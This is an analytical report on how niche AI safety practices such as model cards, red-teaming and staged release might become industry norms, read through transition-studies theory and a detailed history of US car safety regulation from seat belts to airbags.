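# How niche safety practices become industry-wide norms in AI development

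## How transition studies explain the spread of new practices

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) follow several safety practices that were rare or unknown in the industry before 2018. Many publish a model card, a short standard document stating what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. They use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its faults before others do. Some have tried staged release, making a model available in steps, by size, features or user group, while watching for harm. Such practices began with a few researchers or a single company. Other ideas from the same circles spread little, stalled, or lost the support of companies that had adopted them, and it is not obvious in advance which ideas will spread.

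Transition studies is a field of social science that examines how a society changes the way it meets a basic need, as when shipping went from sail to steam. The field is young. Its research network grew from about 200 members in 2010 to almost 1,500 by the end of 2017, according to *A research agenda for the Sustainability Transitions Research Network* (Köhler, Geels and colleagues, 2017). The field's main theory, the multi-level perspective, explains large changes by the interplay of three levels: the niche, where a novelty starts; the regime, which steers the industry; and the landscape of outside conditions.

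Scholars developed the theory to explain changes in technologies such as power stations and cars, not the practices of software companies. Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found no study that applies it to AI safety practices, though journal articles may exist. The closest is Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), which treats AI as a whole as one regime driven by finance, infrastructure, capability and productivity. Herrera asks whether these four stay aligned with one another and with governance, not how one company's safety practice spreads across the industry. The matches between AI events and the theory's terms are therefore this report's interpretation, except where it names an author who makes them.

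### Niche, regime and landscape

A regime is the set of established rules, routines, beliefs and interests that steer how an industry works. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter used the word in 1982 for the shared routines of a community of engineers, which helped explain why engineers keep improving a technology along familiar lines. *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) widens the term to cover users, officials and pressure groups. It sorts a regime's rules into regulative ones (laws and standards), normative ones (roles, values and expectations about proper conduct) and cognitive ones (beliefs about what the problem is and where to look for answers). If a safety practice became part of the regime without a law behind it, it would belong among the normative rules.

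Regimes are hard to shift because of lock-in, the investments, habits and political interests that keep them stable. Geels (2026), in *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions*, distinguishes three kinds. Economic lock-in comes from money sunk in plant and infrastructure, and from the low costs and high performance that incumbents have achieved through scale and experience. Cognitive and social lock-in comes from routines that make people miss developments outside their usual focus, from old ties between firms, and from customers who have arranged their lives around the existing product. Political lock-in arises where regulation favours incumbents and they lobby to keep it that way.

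A niche is a protected setting where a new practice can develop before it can survive ordinary competition. Small networks of committed people, often outsiders, develop the practice there, and the rules among them are still loose. The landscape consists of the wider conditions that an industry cannot change quickly, such as wars, accidents, elections or public mood. Some of these conditions hardly change, some build up over decades, and others arrive as shocks. Geels and Schot add that landscape changes affect an industry only when somebody notices them and turns them into demands on it, a qualification that matters for AI.

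The theory grew out of work by scholars at Twente in the Netherlands. They took from evolutionary economics the idea that inventions vary and markets select among them, and from sociology the idea that people interpret and negotiate both the variation and the selection. Arie Rip and René Kemp (1996) described this process in three layers. Radical innovations emerge in small niches, existing regimes take some of them up, and those finally become part of a slowly changing landscape. Frank Geels (2002) extended this account of how an invention spreads to explain how whole systems change. He broadened regimes to include much more than technology, and argued that a novelty's own progress must coincide with developments in the regime and the landscape.

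Geels divides a transition into four phases. During experimentation, pioneers at the edge of the industry try out versions of an innovation while the regime carries on as before. During stabilisation, the innovation gains a small market, which brings steadier income, and its makers settle on a dominant design that they write into specifications, guidelines and descriptions of best practice. During diffusion, it enters the mainstream and competes directly with the regime. Firms fight over customers, politicians fight over subsidies and rules, and all sides dispute how to describe the problem. Institutionalisation is the last phase, when regulators, professional bodies and users come to treat the innovation as normal.

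For a safety practice, the counterpart of a dominant design would be an agreed template or test procedure, and the counterpart of a market niche might be a few customers or one company's leadership willing to pay for it. A practice can stop in any phase or return to an earlier one, although phase models, as Köhler and colleagues point out, can make transitions look linear and bound for a known end.

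### Two ways out of a niche

Adrian Smith and Rob Raven (2012) supplied the terms that the field now uses for how supporters help a new practice in a niche, which are shielding, nurturing and empowering. Shielding means suspending the usual tests of price and performance. Nurturing covers the learning, network-building and refinement that happen meanwhile. Both appear in a case that Geels and Schot describe for other reasons. In 1838 the British government began to subsidise mail steamers to improve communication within the empire, although steamships cost more to run than sailing ships. With this protected income, a community of builders learned to work with iron and steam.

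The AI safety research community looks like a niche of this sort. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks with a shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and more influence over policy than the community's size would suggest. They also saw a risk that its members would come to think alike. Prizes and reputation provide shielding because they reward work that no customer has asked for. As a result, a method can satisfy such a community and still be of little use to a product team with a launch date.

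Empowering is the outward-facing part, and it is where Smith and Raven draw the distinction most relevant to AI. In fit-and-conform, supporters adapt a practice to the industry's existing rules so that firms can adopt it without changing much else. In stretch-and-transform, they change those rules to favour the practice, as German advocates of renewable power did with a law that obliged utilities to buy it. In AI, a model card that a team can fill in just before launch, using results it already has, is an example of fit-and-conform. If large customers refused to buy undocumented models, or a law banned their sale, that would be stretch-and-transform, because it would change the terms on which firms compete.

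Fit-and-conform is quicker, but incumbents tend to adopt only the elements of a niche practice that suit them, a process that Smith called translation in 2007. Similarly, Geels observes that across whole sectors, the green innovations now spreading fast, such as solar panels and electric cars, fit into existing systems, while deeper changes such as car sharing have stayed small. For AI, this suggests that documents and tests will spread further than any practice that requires a company to reorganise how it makes launch decisions. It also suggests where to expect hollow adoption, in which companies take up the name or form of a practice without its substance.

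### Four pathways

Only some transitions start with a niche overrunning a regime. Geels and Schot sort historical cases by how far the niche has developed when landscape pressure arrives, and by whether the novelty competes with the regime or can be added to it. They count a niche innovation as ready when its design has settled, powerful backers have joined, its price and performance have improved and are expected to keep improving, and it has more than about 5% of the market. If pressure arrives before an innovation is ready, there is nothing to adopt, and the opening may close. If there is no outside pressure, they expect a regime to keep reproducing itself even when radical alternatives exist.

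In transformation, the pressure is moderate and the niche is not ready, so incumbents adjust their own course. Dutch cities changed how they handled sewage in this way. From the 1850s, doctors showed that disease was associated with overflowing cesspools, but city governments were wary of raising taxes on the middle-class men who could vote, and dredged only a few canals. They built sewers only after industrial slums had made the filth worse, Pasteur had explained the cause of disease, and more people had gained the vote. The Hague built its sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam in 1914. The same people and institutions stayed in charge throughout, but their ideas about their job changed.

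Reconfiguration also leaves the incumbents in place, but add-ons that they adopt to solve small problems eventually change the whole arrangement in ways they did not plan. American factory owners first installed electricity for lamps and for fans to clear dust. They later attached motors to individual machines, so the machines no longer had to be lined up along long rotating shafts, and engineers began to redesign the factory around the flow of work. Electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in American industry in 1899 and 25% ten years later.

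In substitution, a newcomer displaces the established technology. Steamships had already developed in a niche when mass emigration from Europe, and then the Suez Canal, which sailing ships could not use, opened large markets to them. They displaced sailing ships between 1870 and 1890. In de-alignment and re-alignment, the regime breaks down before any successor is ready, and several candidates compete until one prevails. Geels and Schot use the horse-drawn carriage as their example but concede that it fits badly, because the electric tram took over quickly (16% of American street railways ran on electricity in 1890 and 97% by 1902) and then lost to the car.

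The transformation and reconfiguration pathways seem to fit AI safety better than substitution does. A model card does not compete with the incumbents' products, so the incumbents themselves would have to adopt it. Geels notes that scholars now regard substitution as the exception in energy and transport too. In the reconfiguration pathway, a modest add-on, such as a routine test before release, could later give someone the authority to hold back a release. The theory gives a reason to look for this effect but is not evidence that it occurs.

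### The regime of frontier AI development

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. The best recent description of how they work comes from outside transition studies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It finds production pressure everywhere. A handful of laboratories compete commercially, the United States and China compete strategically, and people who argue for caution have to prove their case against people who argue for speed. The paper uses these three disasters because investigators had documented them well, and it acknowledges that such cases establish how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often.

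The pressure is strong because so much money is at stake. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed for a public share sale in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, counts $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Revenue had grown by less than 50% in a single quarter, which was considered disappointing. Mowshowitz attributes this to weaker model quality during a period when users disliked three versions of one Claude line and were impressed by a competitor's new model. If that is right, falling behind competitors for a few months slows revenue growth, which explains fast release cycles better than a general preference for speed does. In the filing, Anthropic also describes its core plan as having AI take over AI research, and warns that it will lose to its rivals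 if it fails.

In the same document, Anthropic also tells investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks the filing nonetheless plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so as to look like a normal company. Investors may well tolerate spending on safety, but they have expectations that a research group funded by grants does not have to face.

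The AI industry grew out of academic machine learning, where researchers posted their papers freely, often with code and sometimes with the trained model. Frontier developers have kept only part of that practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found an average of about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The last two scores are not fully comparable, because the 2025 edition used rewritten criteria and a different set of companies. But some of the decline is clear. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens once people use the models. Making open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, does not guarantee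 a high score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all make them, and they averaged 30.

Barkett and colleagues also describe secrecy inside the companies, where safety staff, product staff and executives have different information and a worrying test result may never reach the person who decides on release. They add that developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the regulator that was supposed to check them.

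In the multi-level perspective, the computing commitments are economic lock-in, the habit of treating a launch without mishap as proof of safety is cognitive lock-in, and the companies' power over the standards that bind them is political lock-in. Competition between firms is part of the regime, while competition between the United States and China is part of the landscape, which no firm can end. This classification does not appear in the works just cited.

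### Who pays for a safety practice

Unlike a solar panel, which gives its owner electricity, a safety practice costs its adopter money while much of the benefit goes to other people. Köhler and colleagues describe a similar problem in sustainability transitions. They argue that because sustainability is a public good, firms and consumers have little private reason to supply it and are tempted to leave the effort to others, so public policy has to play a central part.

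Suppose a practice costs a developer c and prevents expected harm worth B to society, and that the developer itself would have borne a share s of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation. Society gains whenever B exceeds c, but a self-interested developer adopts the practice only when sB exceeds c. In a hypothetical case, a test costs $10 million and averts $100 million of expected harm, so it is well worth running for society. A developer that would have borne 5% of the harm declines, because it would spend $10 million to save $5 million.

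Competition makes this worse, because part of c comes from falling behind rivals. A month's delay does a company little harm if everybody waits, but a great deal if nobody else does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by holding out whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone comply. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing this way: the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but any slowing of the frontier had to cover the whole industry. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such a position reflects a real constraint or is an excuse.

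Safety practices differ in c and s, which should affect how they spread. Red-teaming finds faults that would otherwise embarrass the developer, so s is high. A model card takes little work, so c is low. A pause pledge, which is a promise to stop training or release if safeguards fall behind capabilities, has a very high c because it could lose a company its place in the market. The first two should probably spread a long way by fit-and-conform, while the third probably needs a change in the rules. The practices may also differ in how c changes over time. Solar power became cheaper as factories grew and engineers learned, and documentation may similarly become easier with templates and software. Practice doesn't shorten a month's delay, however, and the delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage only if its rivals wait too.

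Safety practices are also harder to verify than technologies such as solar panels. A buyer can see whether a panel produces power, but nobody can see the accidents that a safety practice prevented, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company ran a test carefully or for show. This makes it easier for AI companies to adopt a practice in name only than it was for steamship builders.

### Criticisms of the theory

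The multi-level perspective has drawn steady criticism for twenty years, much of it from people who use it. In an earlier article, *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions: Responses to seven criticisms*, Geels lists complaints about agency, the definition of regimes, a bias towards bottom-up change, explanatory style, method, the landscape as a residual category, and the idea of levels itself. Four of these criticisms matter for AI.

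Frans Berkhout and colleagues (2004) objected that nobody could say where a regime begins and ends. In electricity, the regime might be coal power or the entire system from mine to socket, so what looks like a revolution at the smaller scale is only a change of inputs at the larger one. Geels and Schot replied that the analyst should define the object of study before applying the three levels. Later authors distinguished the tangible system from the rules that govern it and used "regime" only for the rules. Both approaches help, but the analyst still has to choose where to draw the boundary. That choice matters for AI because a practice may be universal among three American companies and unknown among the Chinese makers of open-weight models.

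Geels and Schot define a transition as a change from one regime to another that affects users, policy and culture as well as firms. They exclude upheavals that stay within a single industry. By that definition, the spread of model cards is a change in some of a regime's rules rather than a transition, so the theory applies to it only by extension.

A second criticism is that the approach neglects what people do. Smith, Stirling and Berkhout (2005) called it "overly functionalistic", as though regimes changed because the system required it. Defenders reply that a diagram covering fifty years cannot show lobbying and quarrels, which belong in detailed case studies, and that actors use and rewrite rules as well as follow them. Researchers have since studied power directly, including how incumbents resist change. Caetano Penna and Geels, for example, modelled how an industry responds to public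 pressure. This answers the objection only for researchers who do the detailed work. In AI, a handful of executives can quickly adopt or drop a practice, so an account that doesn't identify the people involved would explain little.

Berkhout and colleagues also criticized transition studies for a bottom-up bias, meaning too much emphasis on change that starts in niches. This criticism has received the best answer. It led to the four transition pathways, and incumbents lead the change in two of them.

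Hindsight is the hardest problem to deal with, because anyone who writes the history of a finished transition knows which niche won and can find a landscape shock that fits. Geels and Schot defend their approach as process theory, which explains outcomes through the order and timing of events rather than by isolating one variable's effect on another. They call the pathways ideal types and admit that several of their own examples mix two, but this flexibility makes the scheme difficult to prove wrong. The vocabulary can also mislead. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) review eleven cases, from magnets to energy systems, and warn that readers often assume such changes are abrupt and irreversible when many are neither. Researchers can partly guard against these problems by studying practices that failed alongside those that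 spread, and by deciding beforehand what would count as success.

### Copying as a rival explanation

A simpler account explains the spread of practices without niches. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) identified three pressures that lead organisations in the same line of work to resemble one another. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises these as coercive pressure from rules and dependence, mimetic pressure to imitate others under uncertainty, and normative pressure from professionalisation. According to *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (2021), organisations gain legitimacy by copying the technologies and practices of others, obeying legislation, and meeting professional standards.

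On this view, a safety practice could spread through the industry even if it doesn't work. A laboratory unsure what responsible conduct looks like publishes whatever the best-regarded laboratory publishes, its staff bring habits from their previous employers, and a large customer or a government requires other practices. In a related threshold model from sociology, each party adopts a practice once enough others have.

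The evidence from AI is mixed. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) came in the middle of their ranking. They suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad score but see no reward for a very good one. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed strikingly similar information, which looks like imitation. However, scores across all 13 companies ranged from 14 to 95, and Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mainly reflects how much each company cares about it rather than industry-wide pressure. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI startups, found that founders variously complied with, avoided and resisted such pressures, with better take-up where regulation and professional expectations agreed.

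The two theories overlap. Geels and Schot take their unit of analysis, the "organisational field" of firms, suppliers, customers and regulators, from DiMaggio and Powell, and they list imitation of successful firms among the ways a regime's rules change. The theories differ on origins and timing. DiMaggio and Powell's pressures explain why the tenth company does what the other nine do, but are less help in explaining where the first company got the idea or why nine followed in one year and not five years earlier. Explaining those requires the concepts of niche and landscape. DiMaggio and Powell's account is the better guide to hollow adoption, because a firm that copies a practice for legitimacy needs only the part that others can see.

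### Four tests of an industry norm

An industry norm is a practice that most developers follow in substance, keep up even when it is burdensome, and are held accountable for skipping. This definition is stricter than "widely adopted" and roughly matches the institutionalisation phase. It comes from neither body of theory, and it provides four tests for whether a practice has become a norm.

The number of developers that follow a practice depends on who is counted, which is the boundary problem again. Frontier developers are the natural group to count for practices aimed at the most capable models, with makers of open-weight models counted separately where their position differs.

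A company can adopt a practice only in part, for example by publishing a document with the right headings and little in it. Wan and colleagues found that developers report many evaluations of their flagship models, but often give too little detail about their methods for outsiders to reproduce them. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety procedure it has and still drift towards disaster. Even when companies carry out a practice in full, this shows that the practice has spread but doesn't show that it makes anyone safer.

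Most practices look secure while they are easy to follow. Whether a practice will last becomes clearer when developers have a reason to drop it, such as when a test would delay a launch, a disclosure would help a competitor, or a rival has already shipped. If nobody has yet had such a reason, the practice is untested, and it would be a mistake to record it as having passed.

Does skipping the practice have consequences, legal or otherwise? Customers can leave, staff can resign, insurers can raise their prices, and other developers can object in public. Meta's score on the transparency index fell 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and the score of Mistral, a French developer, fell 37. A low score carries no penalty beyond embarrassment, and that prospect was evidently not enough to prevent either drop.

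## Car safety in the United States, 1900–1995

For most of the twentieth century, American carmakers blamed drivers for road deaths and held that car design played little part. By the early 1990s they were using airbags to sell cars. Geels and Penna (2015), in *Societal problems and industry reorientation*, found that the industry changed in two stages. In the mid-1960s it reluctantly gave up its denial under pressure from the public and policymakers. It changed its technology, beliefs and sense of mission only in the late 1980s, when buyers began to want safe cars. In the twenty years between, carmakers fitted seat belts that most people did not wear and fought rules that would have required automatic protection.

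### The Dialectic Issue LifeCycle model

Geels and Penna used this case to develop the Dialectic Issue LifeCycle model, which describes how an industry responds as a social problem turns into pressure on it. "Dialectic" refers to the struggle between the people who press for change and the firms that resist. Penna and Geels (2014) summarise the model in *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)* and apply it to a later problem. They distinguish between pressure on a firm's legitimacy, which comes from campaigners, public opinion and policymakers, and economic pressure, which comes through customers and suppliers. Firms can respond to pressure on their legitimacy with lobbying and public relations. Because of lock-in, they seldom change their products substantially until they face economic pressure.

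An issue begins when researchers, campaigners or people who have been harmed describe it. Its causes are still uncertain, and most of the public has not noticed it. Firms ignore the problem or play it down, and they face little pressure to change because, as Geels and Penna note, the critics are few, scattered and powerless.

In the second phase the critics organise, newspapers take an interest, and politicians express concern and set up committees. Firms respond with what Penna and Geels call a closed industry front, often a trade association that disputes the critics' claims and lobbies for all its members. According to Geels and Penna, firms usually argue that there is no problem, that other matters are more urgent, that the causes are unclear, or that the critics are irrational. Once denial starts to damage their credibility, firms put some research money into small improvements, then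 cite these as a reason against regulation. Meanwhile, outsiders such as suppliers and foreign firms start work on more radical solutions.

Formal hearings and investigations mark the third phase. A few "moral consumers" will now pay for a solution. The industry offers voluntary measures in place of regulation and stresses cost and technical difficulty. Firms tell the public that radical solutions are unworkable while privately researching them in case the rules or the market change. Penna and Geels call this defensive hedging.

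The fourth phase starts when public concern is strong enough for national politicians to pass laws that change the industry's economics. Firms fight the laws and then their implementation, but they also invest seriously in the alternatives. Their united opposition starts to break down as some companies see an advantage in moving first. A company that is ahead may even ask for stricter rules, since these raise its competitors' costs.

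The industry fully reorients in the fifth phase, once ordinary customers want the solution or governments have created a market for it through taxes, subsidies or standards. It then sees dealing with the problem as part of its purpose. Geels and Penna add that this reorientation is unlikely unless it also makes economic sense.

### Blaming the driver

Motor vehicles began to cause more injuries than horse-drawn ones around 1910. Police officers, driving instructors and associations led by the National Safety Council called for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful drivers. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, they all assumed that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. Albaum was an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag rules, and served for eighteen years on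 the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which backed the book. These ties are a reason for caution about the book's account of the carmakers' motives, but matter little for its dates and votes.

A few people disagreed early. In 1936 a conference appointed by President Roosevelt concluded that engineering protected drivers from their own folly better than law enforcement did. It asked manufacturers to change their cars voluntarily, and they ignored the request. *Four Paradigms* (2015), an article on the history of traffic safety, warns against inferring that Americans of the time did not care about road deaths. It distinguishes four successive ways of thinking about the problem. Crashworthiness, the idea that a car should protect people when it crashes, was the third, and earlier generations looked for other remedies.

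The idea of crashworthiness came largely from medicine and aviation. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired faces that had hit dashboards, caught the attention of Walter Chrysler, and the 1937 Dodge had handles and knobs less likely to injure people. Studebaker followed in 1939. After World War II began, the established manufacturers neglected the subject.

Hugh DeHaven wanted to know how he had survived a plane crash in the First World War. By 1942 he had concluded that the human body can withstand very large forces for an instant if the structure around it spreads them. He later directed a crash research project at Cornell's medical school, which helped the Indiana State Police collect accident data. A 1952 report showed that in most fatal rural crashes people had flown out of the car, and that those who died inside had mostly hit the doors, the steering assembly or the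 windshield. DeHaven told automotive engineers that motorists travelled like "fragile valuable objects loose inside a container".

William Haddon, a public health physician, turned this work into a general theory. A crash involves two collisions, first the car's and then the occupant's with the inside of the car, and the second causes the injuries. Haddon also argued from the record of public health that measures work better when they don't depend on people's continued cooperation, and chlorinated water was one of his examples.

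The crash researchers were a niche in the sense used in transition studies. Military aviation and private donors supported work that carmakers had not asked for. By 1955 the researchers had won over the American College of Surgeons, which called for belts and safer interiors, and the American Medical Association, which wanted a national body to regulate how manufacturers built cars.

### The first seat belts

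Carmakers adopted the safety features from this research that were easy to add to existing cars. After a Cornell report in 1954 linked deaths to doors that flew open in a crash, they began installing safer latches. During 1955 Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and finally General Motors announced optional seat belts.

Ford went further and built the marketing of its 1956 models around safety. Latches and a redesigned steering assembly were standard, while belts and padded dashboards cost extra. In Ford's own survey, 60% of the public had heard and understood the message, and demand for belts far exceeded the company's plans. But Chevrolet outsold Ford by a wide margin early in the model year, and Ford quietly switched to other themes. Many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. Some Ford executives believed the company would have sold even fewer cars without the campaign, and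 one season's sales are not enough to determine who was right. Ten years later, a Senate committee found that the belief that safety does not sell was still widespread in the industry and blamed it for the neglect of safety engineering.

State law did more than marketing to make seat belts standard. According to an EBSCO reference article, a New York legislative committee recommended in 1959 that factories fit them, and in 1960 the manufacturers' lobbyists defeated a bill to require it. In response to a 1961 New York law, the major manufacturers announced that all 1962 models would have anchor points for lap belts, though not the belts. Soon afterwards they agreed to make front lap belts standard from January 1964. This was a typical third-phase concession, because it was formally voluntary but came when the alternative was a patchwork of state rules that would have been awkward for mass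 production.

### Ralph Nader and the 1966 act

Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966, while carmakers had strong sales and profits. In July 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff questioned their executives on national television. Robert Kennedy asked the leaders of General Motors how much the company had spent on safety research in 1964. They first answered $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion. The company later insisted that the correct figure was $193 million.

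Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had helped plan the hearings, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* late that year. The book brought crash research to a wide public and attacked General Motors' Corvair in particular. General Motors hired private detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial stake in lawsuits over the Corvair. The detectives also looked into his private life and politics. When this became known in 1966, the company's president had to apologise to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee.

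The manufacturers had proposed to write voluntary standards together, with an exemption from antitrust law. After the scandal they stopped resisting a federal law and negotiated over its terms, keeping criminal penalties out of it. Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966. The act required the government to set safety standards for new cars, overrode conflicting state standards, and made manufacturers tell buyers about safety defects. The federal standards had to be practicable and objective, and to specify how a car should perform rather than how to build it.

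Albaum finds no mass movement behind the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. In April 1965, 55% of people in a Gallup poll wanted a law requiring belts in new cars, but 29% had no opinion. A year later, only 12% wanted the government alone to set safety standards, and 55% wanted government and industry to set them together, though Gallup did not offer the option of having no standards. A few doctors, senators and one lawyer had developed the argument for federal standards over a decade. Rising deaths and the news that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader made that argument hard to oppose.

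### Belts that few people wore

The first federal standards, issued in January 1967, required lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats and lap belts everywhere else. In August 1967 General Motors argued against the shoulder belts by showing regulators films of crash tests in which unbelted passengers in the back flew forward and struck the heads of people held in place in front. All the major American manufacturers then said they would leave shoulder belts out of their early 1968 models. Haddon, by then head of the new safety agency, appealed for evidence. Volvo, which had fitted such belts since 1959, supplied a study of 28,000 Swedish crashes. Nobody wearing the belts had died in a crash below 60 miles an hour, while people without belts had died at speeds as low as 12.

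More than three years after seat belts had become standard in the United States, estimates of lap-belt use ran from 15 to 20%. About a third of motorists claimed to wear a belt when they had one, but observers who looked into cars counted only a fifth. Even in Sweden, only about a quarter of drivers wore belts.

Installing seat belts does much less to prevent deaths when few people wear them. Marist Poll's history of attitudes to car safety gives a later estimate that belts reduce fatal injuries to people in the front seats by 45%. If only a fifth of those people buckle up, belts prevent at most about 9% of those deaths (0.45 × 0.20), even with a belt on every seat. The true figure was probably lower, because lap belts protect less well than the later combined lap and shoulder belts and because careful drivers are the most likely to wear belts.

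Carmakers installed seat belts that worked, but drivers decided whether to fasten them, so a count of equipped cars did not measure how many drivers wore them. A safety test in an AI company could fail in a similar way if the testers did their work properly but the people in charge of a launch ignored the results.

Haddon proposed protection that needed no action from the driver. The inventor John Hetrick had filed a patent for an airbag in 1952, but a working device had to detect a crash and fill the bag within about 40 thousandths of a second. The parts supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne led the development with help from Ford. In January 1968 an Eaton spokesman hoped to have a system ready in three or four years, while a Ford spokesman thought ten years more likely. This is the pattern Penna and Geels describe, in which a relative outsider pushes a radical solution and an incumbent explores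 it while keeping expectations low.

### The interlock, the rescission and the Supreme Court

From 1969 the federal safety agency tried to require automatic protection, and carmakers sued and lobbied the White House to delay it. A temporary rule for 1974 models let carmakers choose between automatic protection and an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front fastened their belts. Almost all chose the interlock. It was the most direct way to get people to wear the belts their cars already had, but drivers hated it. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep a car from starting. In October 1974, about a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress prohibited the agency from requiring interlocks and gave itself the power to veto future rules on automatic protection.

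In 1977 the Carter administration issued a new rule that would have phased in automatic protection, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration, which had promised relief to the struggling car industry, rescinded it in October 1981. The agency reasoned that the rule might save few lives because carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, and it had not explained why it didn't. The Court made the government reconsider but did not order it to require airbags.

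In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued a compromise order. Carmakers had to put automatic protection in 10% of their 1987 models, rising to all their 1990 models, but the order would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws on wearing belts by April 1989. Carmakers wanted to avoid airbags, so they paid for campaigns in favour of state belt laws. These campaigns helped to pass laws in many states, beginning with New York in 1984, and the laws finally made people wear belts. But not enough of them met the conditions, so the order stood.

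Geels and Penna call this kind of history cyclical, because an issue can move back and forth between phases as pressure rises and falls. They took the idea from a 1993 typology by Bigelow, Fahey and Mahon, which Penna and Geels (2012) had already used in a study of air pollution from cars. The typology also includes issues that halt when pressure weakens, as air pollution did, and issues that skip phases under intense pressure. The clearest backward steps in car safety seem to be the public's turn against one device, the interlock, in 1974 and the rescission in 1981, when political will gave way to economic worry.

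The 1966 act stayed in force between those setbacks. It gave the insurer grounds to sue and required the government to justify dropping a safety rule. A voluntary commitment by the carmakers would not have offered that protection when attention moved elsewhere.

### Airbags become a selling point

In a 1984 survey cited by Marist Poll, only 37% supported requiring automatic protection such as airbags, and only 42% favoured seat belt laws. But Mercedes-Benz made airbags standard in its American cars in 1986, and Chrysler began to do the same for drivers in its American-built cars in 1988. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1983 to about half by 1990, according to federal surveys, and by 1995 all but one of the states had a belt law.

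Dole's order let manufacturers use either airbags or automatic belts. According to Albaum, buyers preferred airbags because they thought them safer. By the early 1990s, driver airbags appealed to buyers so much that carmakers stopped opposing them. In 1991, when the market was already moving toward airbags, Congress made them compulsory starting with the 1998 models.

Geels and Penna attribute the final change to consumer demand. That seems right for the last stretch, but the federal order had helped create this demand by putting automatic protection into millions of cars. Favourable experience with airbags then encouraged more buyers to ask for them. Airbags later spread through Canada, Australia and much of Europe because customers there had heard of the American experience. Albaum takes this as evidence that regulation and markets are not simple opposites. Carmakers also differed in how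 they introduced new technology. Rosenberg (2010), in *Depth or Breadth*, compared how General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Nissan introduced belts, airbags, hybrids and fuel cells. Some ran several projects side by side, while others first perfected a technology in one or a few applications, and the choice varied with the technology as well as the company.

Airbags were a success, but passenger airbags also injured and sometimes killed children and small adults. Haddon had warned in 1968 against "a forced introduction of an approach before it has been completely evaluated". Carmakers reacted quite differently than they had in the 1950s. They joined insurers and safety groups to promote belts, get children into the back seat, and develop standards for less dangerous airbags. Their response is good evidence of the changed sense of mission in the fifth phase.

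### Low-carbon cars, 1979–2012

The same industry responded differently to climate change. Penna and Geels traced the issue through counts of newspaper articles, congressional records and patents, together with a detailed history. They found that it went through the first three phases and then, from 2005 to the end of their study, stayed in what they call phase 3½, which has some features of both the third and fourth phases.

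In 1989 the three big American carmakers helped to found the Global Climate Coalition, which attacked climate science, and they left it only in 1999 and 2000. In 1990 California passed a radical rule, mainly to reduce local air pollution. It required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales from 1998 and 10% by 2003, with a fine of $5,000 for each car short of the requirement. General Motors had partly prompted the rule. It had shown an electric prototype, the Impact, to prove that it was not a dull company, and the regulators took its plan to sell the car as evidence that the technology was ready. The three companies then coordinated their opposition so that none would get ahead of the others, and in 1996 California dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002.

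Carmakers also used research to fend off regulation. In 1993 they joined a government programme to develop a car that would travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel, and in return obtained a freeze on federal fuel-economy standards. The programme achieved little, although Toyota and Honda responded by speeding up work on their own hybrids. Penna and Geels had assumed that firms begin with symbolic gestures and move on to real technology. Such episodes led them to revise the model, because a prototype or a research partnership can also be a symbolic gesture. They advise policymakers not to treat a company's promises and research programmes as evidence that further policy is unnecessary.

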